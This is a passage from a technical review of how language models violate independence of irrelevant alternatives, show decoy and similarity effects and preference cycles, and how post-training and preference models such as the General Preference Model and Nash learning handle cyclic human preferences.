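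Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, found similarity, decoy and compromise effects in several GPT models. They also found a repulsion effect, in which a decoy reduces choices of the option it resembles. The models showed the same kinds of effects as people, but the effects depended differently on the decoy's position relative to the other options. Since a decoy can attract or repel choices, a model that shows both effects might still choose differently from people on a particular menu.

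### Separating the menu from the order of options

A model that chooses only by list position can appear to show a decoy effect. Suppose it picks the first item in a list of two and the middle item in a list of three. It picks the rival from "rival, target" and the target from "rival, target, decoy", so adding the decoy raises the target's share from zero to 100%. If an experimenter uses every possible order, the model picks each option equally often, and the apparent decoy effect disappears.

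Peng and colleagues describe varying the order of the three purchases, but not the order of the products on each menu. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) used a stricter design in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* to test Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev's main task was to match customers' messages to labels such as banking requests. For each message, they took the correct label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third label and tested every possible order. They also repeated calls to estimate how much the answers varied by chance.

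Every kind of added label changed the odds between the original two, violating independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Even an unrelated news topic, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically shifted the odds by 22% to 26% on messages where both original labels were plausible, after the researchers subtracted chance variation. The shifts were at least as large when the researchers renamed the labels to things like "Option 37" and moved the original wording into a description, so the label names don't explain the effect.

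The most informative test added a paraphrase of the wrong label, much like the second tea in the café.

| Label | Before | After | After, if IIA held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.6% | 64.0% | about 49% |
| Wrong | 34.4% | 23.6% | about 26% |
| Paraphrase of wrong | not offered | 12.4% | about 26% |

Nearly all of the paraphrase's share came from the label it resembled, as in the human similarity effect. The two wordings had unequal shares, so Jev did not treat them as equivalent. Adding the paraphrase did not raise any label's average share, so these figures violate IIA but not regularity.

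Adding a label that resembled the wrong answer, without paraphrasing it, also helped the correct one. The odds of the correct answer rose by about 10% when the added label was listed last and 20% when it was listed first, so the effect depended partly on position. Rajput and colleagues conclude that Jev shows a similarity effect and not a decoy effect. The evidence for the similarity effect is stronger, because a label that resembles another is not a worse version of it, as a decoy would be. The extra label may also reasonably change how a reader interprets the others. For example, if a list contains both "card payment" and "card payment fee", the first label probably doesn't cover fees.

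Two other models show that satisfying IIA is not always an advantage. Kev-4B scores each option separately, so adding a third barely changed the odds between the first two. But it also gave the paraphrase a full share of the probability, which left less for the correct answer. Qwen3.5-4B, a base model, had the full list in its prompt, and adding one option typically changed its odds by a factor of two to three.

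Larger menus distorted Jev's odds further. With 255 options, most of them unrelated to the message, the odds typically changed by a factor of about 2.8, and accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4%. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) found violations of IIA in two more models. Predictions made by combining their answers to two-option questions missed the probability of the correct answer on a larger menu by an average of 9 to 23 percentage points. Some of the trouble with long lists comes from the order of the options. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that early options came to dominate models' choices as the number of candidates grew. Combining answers from different orders made the models more reliable.

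### Reading utility from a model's scores

Unlike these classification questions, which have correct answers, a choice between investments can depend on taste. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The prompt ended with "I choose Option", and the model had to answer with a single label, without reasoning first.

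To produce a token, a language model first computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It divides the scores by the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, and converts them into probabilities with the version of the Bradley-Terry formula for menus of more than two options. Since that formula describes a random utility model, Buchanan and Foster treat the scores as utilities. They measure the strength of a preference by the difference between the scores of "A" and "B".

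As with a reward model, the formula guarantees consistency only within one prompt. Buchanan and Foster ran six tests. Two were for transitivity and for IIA, which they tested by adding a third portfolio worse than both of the others. The remaining four were:

- Completeness: does the model answer with one of the available labels?
- Reflexivity: does it give two labels the same probability when the portfolios are identical?
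- Monotonicity: does it prefer a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk?
- Continuity: as a portfolio improves from worse than a fixed alternative to better, does the preference pass through indifference?

Each portfolio appeared as both A and B in the comparisons, which allows a correction for position bias. Suppose a model's scores favour X over Y by one point, and position A adds three points. A's score minus B's is then 1 + 3 = 4 when X is in position A, and −1 + 3 = 2 when Y is. Half the difference between these gaps is one point, which is the model's preference for X. The reflexivity test omits this correction because it is meant to measure the bias.

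All 12 models had perfect scores for monotonicity and continuity. Eleven scored at least 0.957 for transitivity, where chance would give about 0.5, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. Every model also behaved as if risk-averse. But none scored above 0.920 for independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and many failed to treat identical portfolios alike. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models respond coherently to returns and risks, but that irrelevant features of the menu change the strength of their preferences.

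The table gives results for the seven open-weight models, whose scores the researchers could read exactly. The last column shows how many points a model's score rises for each one-unit increase in its estimated utility for a portfolio.

| Model | Reflexivity | Transitivity | IIA | Score points per unit of utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.039 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.098 |
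| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.162 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.311 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.249 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.632 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.482 |

The IIA index is 2 / (1 + exp(|D|)), where D is the change in the log-odds between the two original portfolios. An index of 0.92 means the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2, and an index of 0.122 means they changed by a factor of about 15.

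A low index can exaggerate how much a model's choices change. Suppose one portfolio is worth five units of utility more than another, and adding a third shrinks the gap between the first two portfolios' scores by a fifth for both Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma 4's gap falls from 7.4 to 5.9 and its index is 0.37, while Llama 3.1 8B's gap falls from 0.20 to 0.16 and its index is 0.98. Despite its lower index, Gemma 4 still chooses the better portfolio more than 99% of the time. Buchanan and Foster note that the instability affects actual choices only when a model is close to indifferent.

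They suggest that sensitivity to position causes the violations, because models with a strong position bias tend to have a low IIA index. But Gemma 2 has little position bias and a low index, while Ministral 3 has a strong bias and a high index. The size of a model's scores fits the table better. Ranking the seven models from the smallest scores per unit of utility to the largest gives the same order as their IIA results, apart from one neighbouring pair. Score size does not explain everything, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has large scores but an IIA index of 0.802.

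For some of the proprietary models, the researchers had to estimate probabilities from repeated answers. Random variation in those answers lowers the index even if the true odds never change, because the formula counts a change in either direction as a violation. Rajput and colleagues' method of subtracting chance variation would avoid this problem.

The third portfolio also differed from a usual decoy because it was worse than both of the others, and so gave no reason to favour either one. The hiring experiments suggest that such an option has little influence on models' choices. These results are therefore good evidence that a model's odds depend on the menu, but they don't show a human-like decoy effect.

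### Situational cues and shopping agents

Context can also change a choice when the menu stays the same. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models a choice between a standard and a premium version of a product, presenting the purchase as a treat in some prompts and as a practical necessity in others. Such a cue can indicate what the buyer wants, so responding to it may be reasonable. Because the cue adds no option to the menu, it cannot test IIA or regularity.

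Like people, every model chose the premium product more often when the cue suggested pleasure than when it suggested practicality. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose it with the pleasure cue. The experiment presented the options in both orders, so a preference for the first position does not explain the difference.

The researchers also tested a theory of why people respond to these cues, which predicts that a shopper buying a treat will care more about quality and less about price. They varied price and quality separately and measured how strongly ten of the models responded to each. Across combinations of model and cue, 26% changed in both predicted ways, 62% in one and 12% in neither. About 25% would have matched the theory by chance if the response to each feature had been equally likely to move in either direction, independently of the other. Similar changes in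 choice can therefore come from different processes, so a decoy effect in a model would not show that it compares options as people do.

Reasoning did not reliably remove the influence of the cues, and sometimes increased it. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that limited thinking, a common explanation of human biases, does not explain the models' behaviour.

Experiments on AI shopping agents have mostly changed the products' features and presentation, without adding decoys. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials. For 14 of them, a higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by 30 to 80 percentage points. For GPT-4o Mini, the increase was about 20 points, more than four times the human figure. Two models responded weakly to ratings because they mostly chose according to the order of the products. According to the MIT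 Media Lab's account of the project, agents were far more susceptible than people to all the features it manipulated. But choosing a higher-rated product can be sensible, so a stronger response than people's is not necessarily a stronger bias.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much more a product could cost before a seller's message stopped helping it. They varied the products' positions and which one carried the message. At equal prices, agents chose the promoted product at least 95% of the time under six different messages, but the price increase needed to reduce its share to half ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. When a model already chooses one product almost every time, its choice rate can hide large differences in influence. The digital twins' strong preference for the target could have hidden a decoy effect in the same way. A better test would first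 adjust the prices until the twins chose each of the original products about half the time.

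## Experiments that trace a model's inconsistencies to its training

Tests of finished models can show that their choices form cycles or change with the menu, but not where the inconsistency came from. To find the source, some researchers have compared models before and after a stage of training, or changed the training data and measured the effect. Most of this work concerns other biases, such as loss aversion and anchoring (being swayed by an irrelevant number). Only three of the studies below measured decoy effects or cycles, and none of those three traced either to human choices.

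### Decoy effects before and after fine-tuning

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested base models and their fine-tuned versions on menus of frying pans, phones, cars and properties. Each option had a price and a quality rating, and they presented the options in every order. Their score is the target's share of choices when the decoy is present minus its share when the decoy is absent, so a positive score violates regularity.

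| Model | Training | Score when the target costs more | Score when the target costs less |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | base | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| DaVinci-002 | fine-tuned | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| DaVinci-003 | fine-tuned, with human feedback | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 | base | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | fine-tuned | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | base | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | fine-tuned | 0.24 | −0.03 |

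Most of the scores rise with fine-tuning, and Itzhak and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning introduces or amplifies the bias. But a model whose choices don't depend on the products would score below zero. If it picks at random, or always picks the last option, it chooses the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, so its score is ⅓ − ½, or about −0.17. DaVinci chose the last option almost every time, which explains its two scores. A rise from −0.17 towards zero may mean only that the model's choices have started to depend on the products.

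Three of the eight fine-tuned scores are clearly above zero, but one of them, from Flan-T5, has another possible explanation. Without a decoy, Flan-T5 chose the more expensive product nearly every time, so the cheaper product's share could hardly fall, and any change would look like a decoy effect. The same preference explains Flan-T5's score of −0.18 when the expensive product was the target. That product's share could only fall, and some of it went to decoys that cost even more.

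GPT-4 had the largest decoy effect, at 0.38 for expensive targets and 0.05 for cheap ones. In people, decoys likewise tend to raise the absolute share of a higher-quality brand but not of a cheaper one. Mistral 7B Instruct has the same asymmetry, while DaVinci-003 and Flan-T5 have the reverse. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's base version, so outside researchers can't tell from this result which stage of training produced the effect.

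A base model may also have a bias that the test misses because the model doesn't follow the question format. Itzhak and colleagues measured the certainty effect, a preference for sure outcomes over risky ones with a higher expected value. The base Mistral model scored 0.03, but its score rose to 0.31 when the prompt began with a few unrelated example questions. The fine-tuned version, Mistral 7B Instruct, scored 0.29 without examples. The other base models' scores stayed low, but the Mistral result shows that a bias can seem to come from fine-tuning when the base model already had it.

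### Training on data with the cycles removed

*ELSPR* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which cycles were removed from the training data of AI judges. The researchers fine-tuned some models on all the comparisons made by a larger language model, Qwen2.5-Max, and others on a cleaned set without the comparisons that formed cycles. On four of five test sets, the models trained on the cleaned data were less intransitive than both the models trained on the raw data and Qwen2.5-Max itself. On the fifth, the other models declared more ties, which lowered their measured intransitivity.

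This is good evidence that a model's cycles depend partly on cycles in its training data, but a language model made all the comparisons, so it isn't evidence that models inherit cycles from people. The comparisons that form loops are also likely to be between nearly equal options, so the cleaned data may have helped by being less noisy in general.

For human gambles, the only evidence is a comparison of base and fine-tuned models. Song and colleagues found 11 violations among the Llama models, all in fine-tuned versions, and say they cannot determine why.

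### The base model and the instruction data

A bias that appears after fine-tuning could come from the fine-tuning data or from something the base model had already learned. To separate these two sources, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instructions with example responses, Flan and Tulu-2. They trained each combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples, and tested the resulting 12 models for 32 biases.

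One test measured how much more readily a model accepts a valid argument when its conclusion is believable than when the argument is about made-up objects. The table gives the average score over three seeds.

| Base model | Fine-tuned on Flan | Fine-tuned on Tulu-2 |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| OLMo | −0.23 | −0.20 |

Changing the instruction data made almost no difference, while changing the base model reversed the sign.

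The pattern was much weaker across all the biases together. Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as coordinates and measured the distances between models. Models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, compared with 1.33 for models with different bases. Models trained on the same instruction data were 1.24 apart, compared with 1.28 for those trained on different instruction data. Sharing a base model therefore made more difference than sharing instruction data, and the same was true of six publicly available models built on Llama 2 and Mistral.

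Chance also had a large effect on some individual biases. When the researchers fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu-2 three times, its scores for status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. Someone who compared one base model with one fine-tuned version could easily mistake a difference like this for an effect of the data.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases originate mainly in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. But OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and pretraining text, so the experiment can't show that human writing caused the difference in their biases. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers would have to pretrain the same model on different collections of it, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive.

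The 32 biases include loss aversion, framing and the certainty effect, but not the decoy effect, the compromise effect or cycles. The 2023 study had a decoy test, but the 2025 study reused only the earlier study's tests of certainty and belief. It is therefore unknown whether menu effects also follow the base model.

### Whether post-training makes models less like people

Post-training is everything developers do to a base model after pretraining, including fine-tuning on instructions and learning from human feedback. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of post-training with Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. They gave each model a transcript up to a certain point and recorded the probability it assigned to what the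 person did next.

Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, both below the 0.2 that a common rule of thumb counts as small. But the gap has widened in the Qwen family, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models have become better at predicting people.

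This is compatible with the finding that fine-tuning increases biases, because a model can become both more biased and less human-like. GPT-4's decoy score of 0.38 is about four times the average 9.2-point increase that Huber and colleagues measured in people. On menus like theirs, a model with an effect that strong could predict people's choices worse than a model with no decoy effect.

Binz and colleagues also gave the models details about each participant, such as age, nationality and education. This changed the accuracy of the predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations. A short description of a person is therefore probably not enough for a model to recover cycles that cancel out across the whole population.

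*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with post-trained counterparts from the same developers. The models predicted 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as whether to accept an offer in a negotiation. In 213 of 235 valid comparisons, the base model's predictions correlated more strongly with people's decisions than the post-trained model's did. In bargaining, the typical gap in correlation was 0.22 for the smallest models and 0.36 for the largest.

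But post-trained models were better at predicting decisions without a history. They won 61 comparisons to 32 in the first round of bargaining, then lost 82 to 4 from the second round on. They also won 62 to 28 on 1,001 choices between two lotteries, the closest of these tasks to Tversky's gambles. Shapira and colleagues argue that human feedback rewards behaviour that people approve of, so it helps a model predict people when they behave as theory recommends but hurts when they retaliate, bluff or return favours.

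The lottery result seems to conflict with Psych-201, where post-training made predictions worse in every domain. One difference is that the Psych-201 transcripts cover whole sessions, so most predictions come after a history of earlier choices. The two papers also measure success differently. Suppose people choose the first of two lotteries 50%, 60% and 70% of the time on three problems, and a model predicts 10%, 50% and 90%. Its predictions correlate perfectly with people's choices, but its average prediction penalty is 0.89, compared with 0.69 for a model that always predicts 50%. This kind of overconfidence worsens a model's score on Binz and colleagues' measure but not on Shapira and colleagues'. However, Binz and colleagues found that overconfidence alone can't explain their result, because post-training also made the models' most likely answers less accurate.

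Neither paper reports separate results for cycles or menu effects. Psych-201 appears to include a few relevant experiments, such as one on how similarity between options affects choices learned from experience, but the researchers averaged results over much broader domains. A model could also predict lottery choices well without reproducing any cycles, since accurate prediction depends mostly on which lotteries people find attractive.

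### Models trained on human choices

If models pick up inconsistency by imitating people, the effect should be easiest to find in a model trained specifically to imitate human choices. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned such a model from Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 has more than 10 million choices from 160 experiments. The researchers trained the model only on the participants' responses, not on the surrounding instructions, and held out a tenth of the participants for testing.

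On these new participants, Centaur's average prediction penalty was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, while Llama gave 56%. It also predicted people better than Llama in experiments outside its training data. Binz and colleagues later measured an average gain of 0.28 standard deviations on the new tasks in Psych-201. Post-training can therefore make a model more like people when human behaviour is the target.

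None of these results shows whether Centaur reproduces a decoy effect, a compromise effect or a cycle. The closest test used a game in which people learn by trial and error which of three options pays best. Centaur's training had included similar games with two options, and it predicted choices in the new game well, with a penalty of 0.42 against Llama's 0.62. But the test did not compare people's choices between the same two options with and without the third, so it could not measure menu dependence. Another experiment, on products rated by several experts, had only two products in each choice.

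Centaur's accuracy doesn't settle the matter either, because missing the 60% cycle described earlier adds only 0.02 to a model's penalty on those choices. Centaur's average gain over Llama was 0.14, so it could have achieved nearly all of that without capturing weak cycles at all. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticises inferring human-like thinking from Centaur's predictions, and argues that anyone evaluating such a model must examine its training data closely.

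A direct experiment would be feasible, because Buchanan and Foster have already fine-tuned an open model to have particular attitudes to risk, and its choices closely matched their targets. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on the choices of people who repeat their cycles, and another on the choices of people who don't, then give both copies new gambles.

### Copying behaviour described in a prompt

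Changing a prompt takes much less work than changing the training data, and it can show what a model does with reports of human behaviour. Yechiam and Tarabeih propose two ways a model could become biased other than by simply copying people's biased preferences. It might infer a preference from behaviour that doesn't reveal one, as a model did when told that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. It might also copy behaviour that the text describes as a mistake.

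One of their experiments showed models the results of an invented study in which people were offered coin-toss bets that would win them $6 or lose them between $2 and $7. Some prompts reported that people were loss-averse, and others that people took most of the bets. The models then said which bets they would accept themselves. After reading about loss-averse people, GPT-4o weighed losses 1.26 times as heavily as gains, compared with 1.07 after reading about people who took most of the bets. The figures for Qwen 2.5 were 1.74 and 0.94. The stated number of participants, 10,583 or 43, made almost no difference, although a result from 43 people is much weaker evidence about people in general.

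GPT-4o copied loss aversion from an abstract that called it a bias, and also from the full paper, though less strongly. Its choices implied a loss-aversion ratio of 1.52 when it was given the paper that reported 1.96, and 1.08 when it was given the paper that reported 1.07.

The label may still have an effect, because the papers differed in how much loss aversion they reported, and no two conditions described the same behaviour, one as a bias and the other as sensible. The experiment with the invented study is stronger evidence of copying, since its prompt did not tell the models to use only the information provided, but it did not call the behaviour a bias. None of the experiments involved a decoy or a cycle, so they don't show whether published descriptions of Tversky's gambles make models choose as his participants did.

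### Longer reasoning

A model might copy a bias when it answers immediately but correct it when it reasons first. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this on seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen. It compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, and varied the limit on how long the reasoning models could reason. The 30 questions covered six biases and came from the benchmark that supplied most of the 32 biases in the seed and data-swapping experiment.

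The reasoning models' biases were larger by an average of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was not statistically significant. More thinking did not reliably shrink the biases in any model, though the range of thinking was sometimes narrow. GPT-5.1, for example, used about 117 thinking tokens whether its limit was 1,024 or 8,192. Claude Haiku 4.5 gives a better test because its thinking ranged from none to an average of 620 tokens, and the size of its biases didn't reliably change.

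Anchoring was the only bias that the models clearly shared with people. For four of the other five biases, including framing and loss aversion, all seven models tended in the opposite direction from people. With only five questions per bias, the reversal was statistically reliable only for framing. A model that reacts to framing in the opposite way from people probably did not learn that reaction by copying them.

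The study did not test cycles or menu effects, and the earlier evidence on whether reasoning makes choices more transitive is mixed.

### The same choice rates for different reasons

Even when a model is biased in the same direction as people, the cause may be different. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* shows this with a 100-round game. Option A always gives 0 points. Option B gives 1 point 90% of the time and takes away 10 points otherwise, an average loss of 0.1 points per round. The players don't know these odds, but after each round they see the results of both options.

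People chose B 71% of the time, as if they gave too little weight to the rare loss. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash also chose B most of the time, between 74% and 90% depending on the model and how the prompt presented the history. But a player who picks whatever paid more in the last round would choose B 90% of the time, because B pays more in 90% of rounds. This rule matched 81% to 98% of the models' choices but only 67% of people's.

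The difference is clearest after a loss of 10 points. The models avoided B in the next round, then mostly went back to it. People were most willing to choose B three rounds after the loss and then gradually became more cautious, a pattern also seen in earlier experiments.

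## Methods that represent cycles and menu effects

A reward model based on Bradley-Terry cannot fit a cycle among responses to one prompt, and it gives a response the same score whatever the alternatives. Several newer models drop one of these restrictions, so they can represent inconsistent choices. This helps them predict people's choices only if those choices contain the inconsistency.

### The General Preference Model

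The General Preference Model, which *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* introduced, gives each response a vector, or list of numbers, in place of a single score. In the simplest version each vector has two numbers. If A's vector is (a₁, a₂) and B's is (b₁, b₂), the log-odds of choosing A over B are

s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

Swapping A and B reverses the sign, a property called skew-symmetry. The two probabilities therefore always add up to 100%, and the order of the responses makes no difference.

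If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Cycles become possible when the vectors point in different directions. For vectors of length one, s(A, B) is the sine of the angle from A anticlockwise to B. Suppose three vectors are at equal angles in a plane:

| Response | Angle | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (1, 0) |
| B | 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) |
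| C | 240° | (−0.5, −0.87) |

The angles from A to B, from B to C and from C to A are all 120°. The sine of 120° is 0.87, so all three log-odds are 0.87. The model predicts that people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time.

Longer vectors make the cycle stronger, and vectors of unequal length can make it uneven. For example, the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 2.2) and (0, −0.41) reproduce the cycle in which A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%. The Bradley-Terry fit got two of those three majorities wrong. With enough numbers in each vector, the model can represent any set of pairwise probabilities between 0 and 1.

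A neural network that takes both responses as input can also represent cycles, but it has to run once for every pair. Comparing 100 responses takes 4,950 runs, whereas the General Preference Model needs only 100 vectors. The network's output can also change when the order of the two responses changes.

To test the General Preference Model on cycles, the researchers built a dataset from UltraFeedback, in which an AI model had rated responses for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions. They looked for sets of three responses in which A was rated above B on one criterion, B above C on a second, and C above A on a third, and recorded each set as three preferences: A over B, B over C and C over A. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly in all four versions of the dataset, while the Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50% and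 63%. No ranking can match more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so a model that gives each response a single score could not have exceeded 67%.

These cycles come from switching the criterion between pairs, so they do not show that people's own preferences cycle. Someone who judged every pair by honesty, or by the total of the four ratings, would never produce a cycle.

The paper also presents two examples as cycles that occur while the criteria stay the same. In one, three responses to a question about an arts centre have total ratings of 14, 13 and 17, which rank them clearly. The claimed cycle is based on a statement that some evaluators would prefer the second response to the third and others would prefer the third to the first, but the example includes no record of anyone's choices.

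Ordinary preference data are a better test of whether the extra flexibility helps. The researchers trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a set of prompts, each with a better and a worse response. With a small language model, Gemma 2B, as the base, the General Preference Model scored 82.3% and Bradley-Terry 74.9%. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* and got 81.0% and 79.8%. Most of the original gap therefore came from an unusually low Bradley-Terry score. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 1.3 points in the original and 0.7 in the repeat.

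The original researchers also used both models to train language models. After three rounds, GPT-4-Turbo compared the results in four set-ups. In all four, the language models trained with the General Preference Model won more comparisons, but they also wrote longer answers and had lower scores after adjustment for length.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Huang and colleagues point out that the two-number version cannot represent a cycle together with a fourth response that beats everything in it. A vector beats only those that lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, and the three vectors in a cycle never fit within half a turn. Their hybrid model solves this by bringing back the single score:

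log-odds of A over B = [r(A) − r(B)] + s(A, B).

The first part is a Bradley-Terry model and the second is a General Preference Model. A high enough Bradley-Terry score lets the fourth response beat the other three, while the General Preference Model keeps the cycle among those three.

Huang and colleagues also argue that longer vectors would not always solve the problem, but their proof assumes that the vectors of the responses in the cycle are already fixed. Their own construction shows that if the vectors can be chosen freely, vectors of four numbers are enough to represent a cycle of any length and a response that beats every response in it.

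They tested the hybrid on artificial cycles, again built by switching criteria, and on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four responses. The table shows each method's best average score on RewardBench 2.

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

On the artificial data, the hybrid learned faster than the General Preference Model and ended up more accurate. Its gains on RewardBench 2 are about one point and are hard to attribute to its handling of cycles, because when Huang and colleagues removed one technical component at a time, the average changed by between −1.1 and +0.6 points. They also highlight the category in which several answers are equally good, but with Llama the hybrid led there by 74.5% to 73.5%. These percentages are consistent with a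 set of 102 questions, in which case the lead would be one question.

The size of the second part also does not measure how cyclic people's preferences are, because the two parts separate cleanly only if the vectors average zero. In one trained model, the average was about (0.13, −0.51), and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the second part may have captured some of the ranking.

They then used the hybrid to train a language model, gradually increasing the weight on the cyclic part. In the first of three rounds, the ranking part had a weight of 2 and the cyclic part 0. By the third, the weights were 1.58 and 0.42, so the cyclic part never reached half its full weight of 1. With the Llama-based hybrid, the resulting model won 41.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval after an adjustment for length. It won 40.6% when both parts had full weight throughout, and 38.7% when training started with the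 cyclic part and gradually added the ranking.

Both models preserve a cycle if the data contain one. Neither paper shows that this helps predict inconsistent human choices, and allowing for cycles barely improved predictions of the Chatbot Arena votes that Bakshi and colleagues analysed.

### Nash learning from human feedback

If a preference model contains a cycle, there may be no best response for a language model to learn. Munos, Valko and colleagues proposed looking for the best mix of responses instead (*Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). Their method resembles the game between two agents that Christiano suggested. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with the first study of this learning problem, and Munos and colleagues developed it for language models.

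They first train a network to predict how often people prefer one response to another, without the Bradley-Terry assumption. They then look for the mix π that does best against its strongest rival:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π, π′).

Here P(π, π′) is the probability that a person prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing its own mix of responses. No rival beats the solution more than half the time on average.

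In the same uneven cycle, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%. Let a, b and c be the shares of the three responses in the mix. A's chance of winning is 0.4 above even against B and 0.1 below even against C, so A breaks even against the mix if 0.4b = 0.1c. By the same reasoning, B breaks even if 0.4a = 0.1c. C's share must therefore be four times A's and four times B's, so the equilibrium is 1/6 A, 1/6 B and 2/3 C. Training that fully maximised the Bradley-Terry scores would produce only A.

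The equilibrium avoids some problems with fitting a single score. Adding four copies of C reversed the Bradley-Terry ranking, but in the equilibrium the copies would split C's two-thirds probability. Nash learning also chooses A in the earlier example, where A beat both other responses by 60 to 40 but the Bradley-Terry fit ranked B first.

Munos and colleagues give another example, with three groups of annotators of nearly equal size. One group prefers Y to X, another X to Z, and the third Z to Y, and each is indifferent about the other pairs. Fully maximising a reward model's scores produces only X if the first group is slightly smaller than the others, and only Y if it is slightly larger. The equilibrium gives X, Y and Z probabilities close to a third each, and these change smoothly with the size of the groups.

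In practice, developers add the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The game then has a single equilibrium, which satisfies

π(A) ∝ μ(A) × exp(P(A, π) / β),

where μ(A) is the response's probability under the starting model, P(A, π) is how often A beats the mix, and β is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model gives A, B and C equal probability and β is 0.1, the equilibrium in the worked example is about 39% A, 13% B and 48% C.

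Finding this equilibrium is harder than maximising a score. A model that trains against its latest version can keep changing strategy without settling, like someone who always switches to whatever would have won the last round of rock-paper-scissors. Averaging all the past versions solves this in theory, but storing them would take too much memory. Munos and colleagues instead train the model against a blend of its current version and the starting model, and prove that this converges in a simplified setting. Later work such as *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) offers other algorithms. According to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), all the Nash learning algorithms it discusses are designed to find the same penalised equilibrium.

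Munos and colleagues tested Nash learning on text summaries, using the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. The best Nash version beat a model trained with an ordinary reward model in 59.8% of comparisons, but a version that trained only against itself won 48.9%. They say the experiment was not meant to show that either approach is superior. It also does not show that Nash learning predicts human choices better, because the preference model makes those predictions and the equilibrium only determines how the system uses them.

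Nash learning can make a system's choices more cyclic than people's. Suppose a user asks the system to choose between two of the options, and annotators prefer answers that match their own choices. Without a penalty, the system always gives the majority's answer, so it picks A over B, B over C and C over A, even though two of these majorities are only 60%.

The method can also create menu dependence. With only A and B available, the system never chooses B. Adding C raises B's share to 1/6, which violates regularity. The method therefore preserves the cycle between pairs but chooses by chance when all three options are available.

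### Whether a random mix is an acceptable answer

The case for mixing is strongest when a cycle comes from lasting disagreement between people. If equal thirds of the population rank three styles of poem A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, an equal mix gives each group its favourite a third of the time, while a single style would always disappoint the same people. Mixing would be reasonable here, and Munos and colleagues argue that it reflects the diversity of human preferences better than one answer for everyone.

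But the method does not always protect minorities. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or a penalty, the equilibrium mixes responses only if no response beats every other by majority. If 51% of people rank A first and 49% rank B first, the system always produces A. The 49% would never get B, although they are a larger minority than any of the three groups in the cycle.

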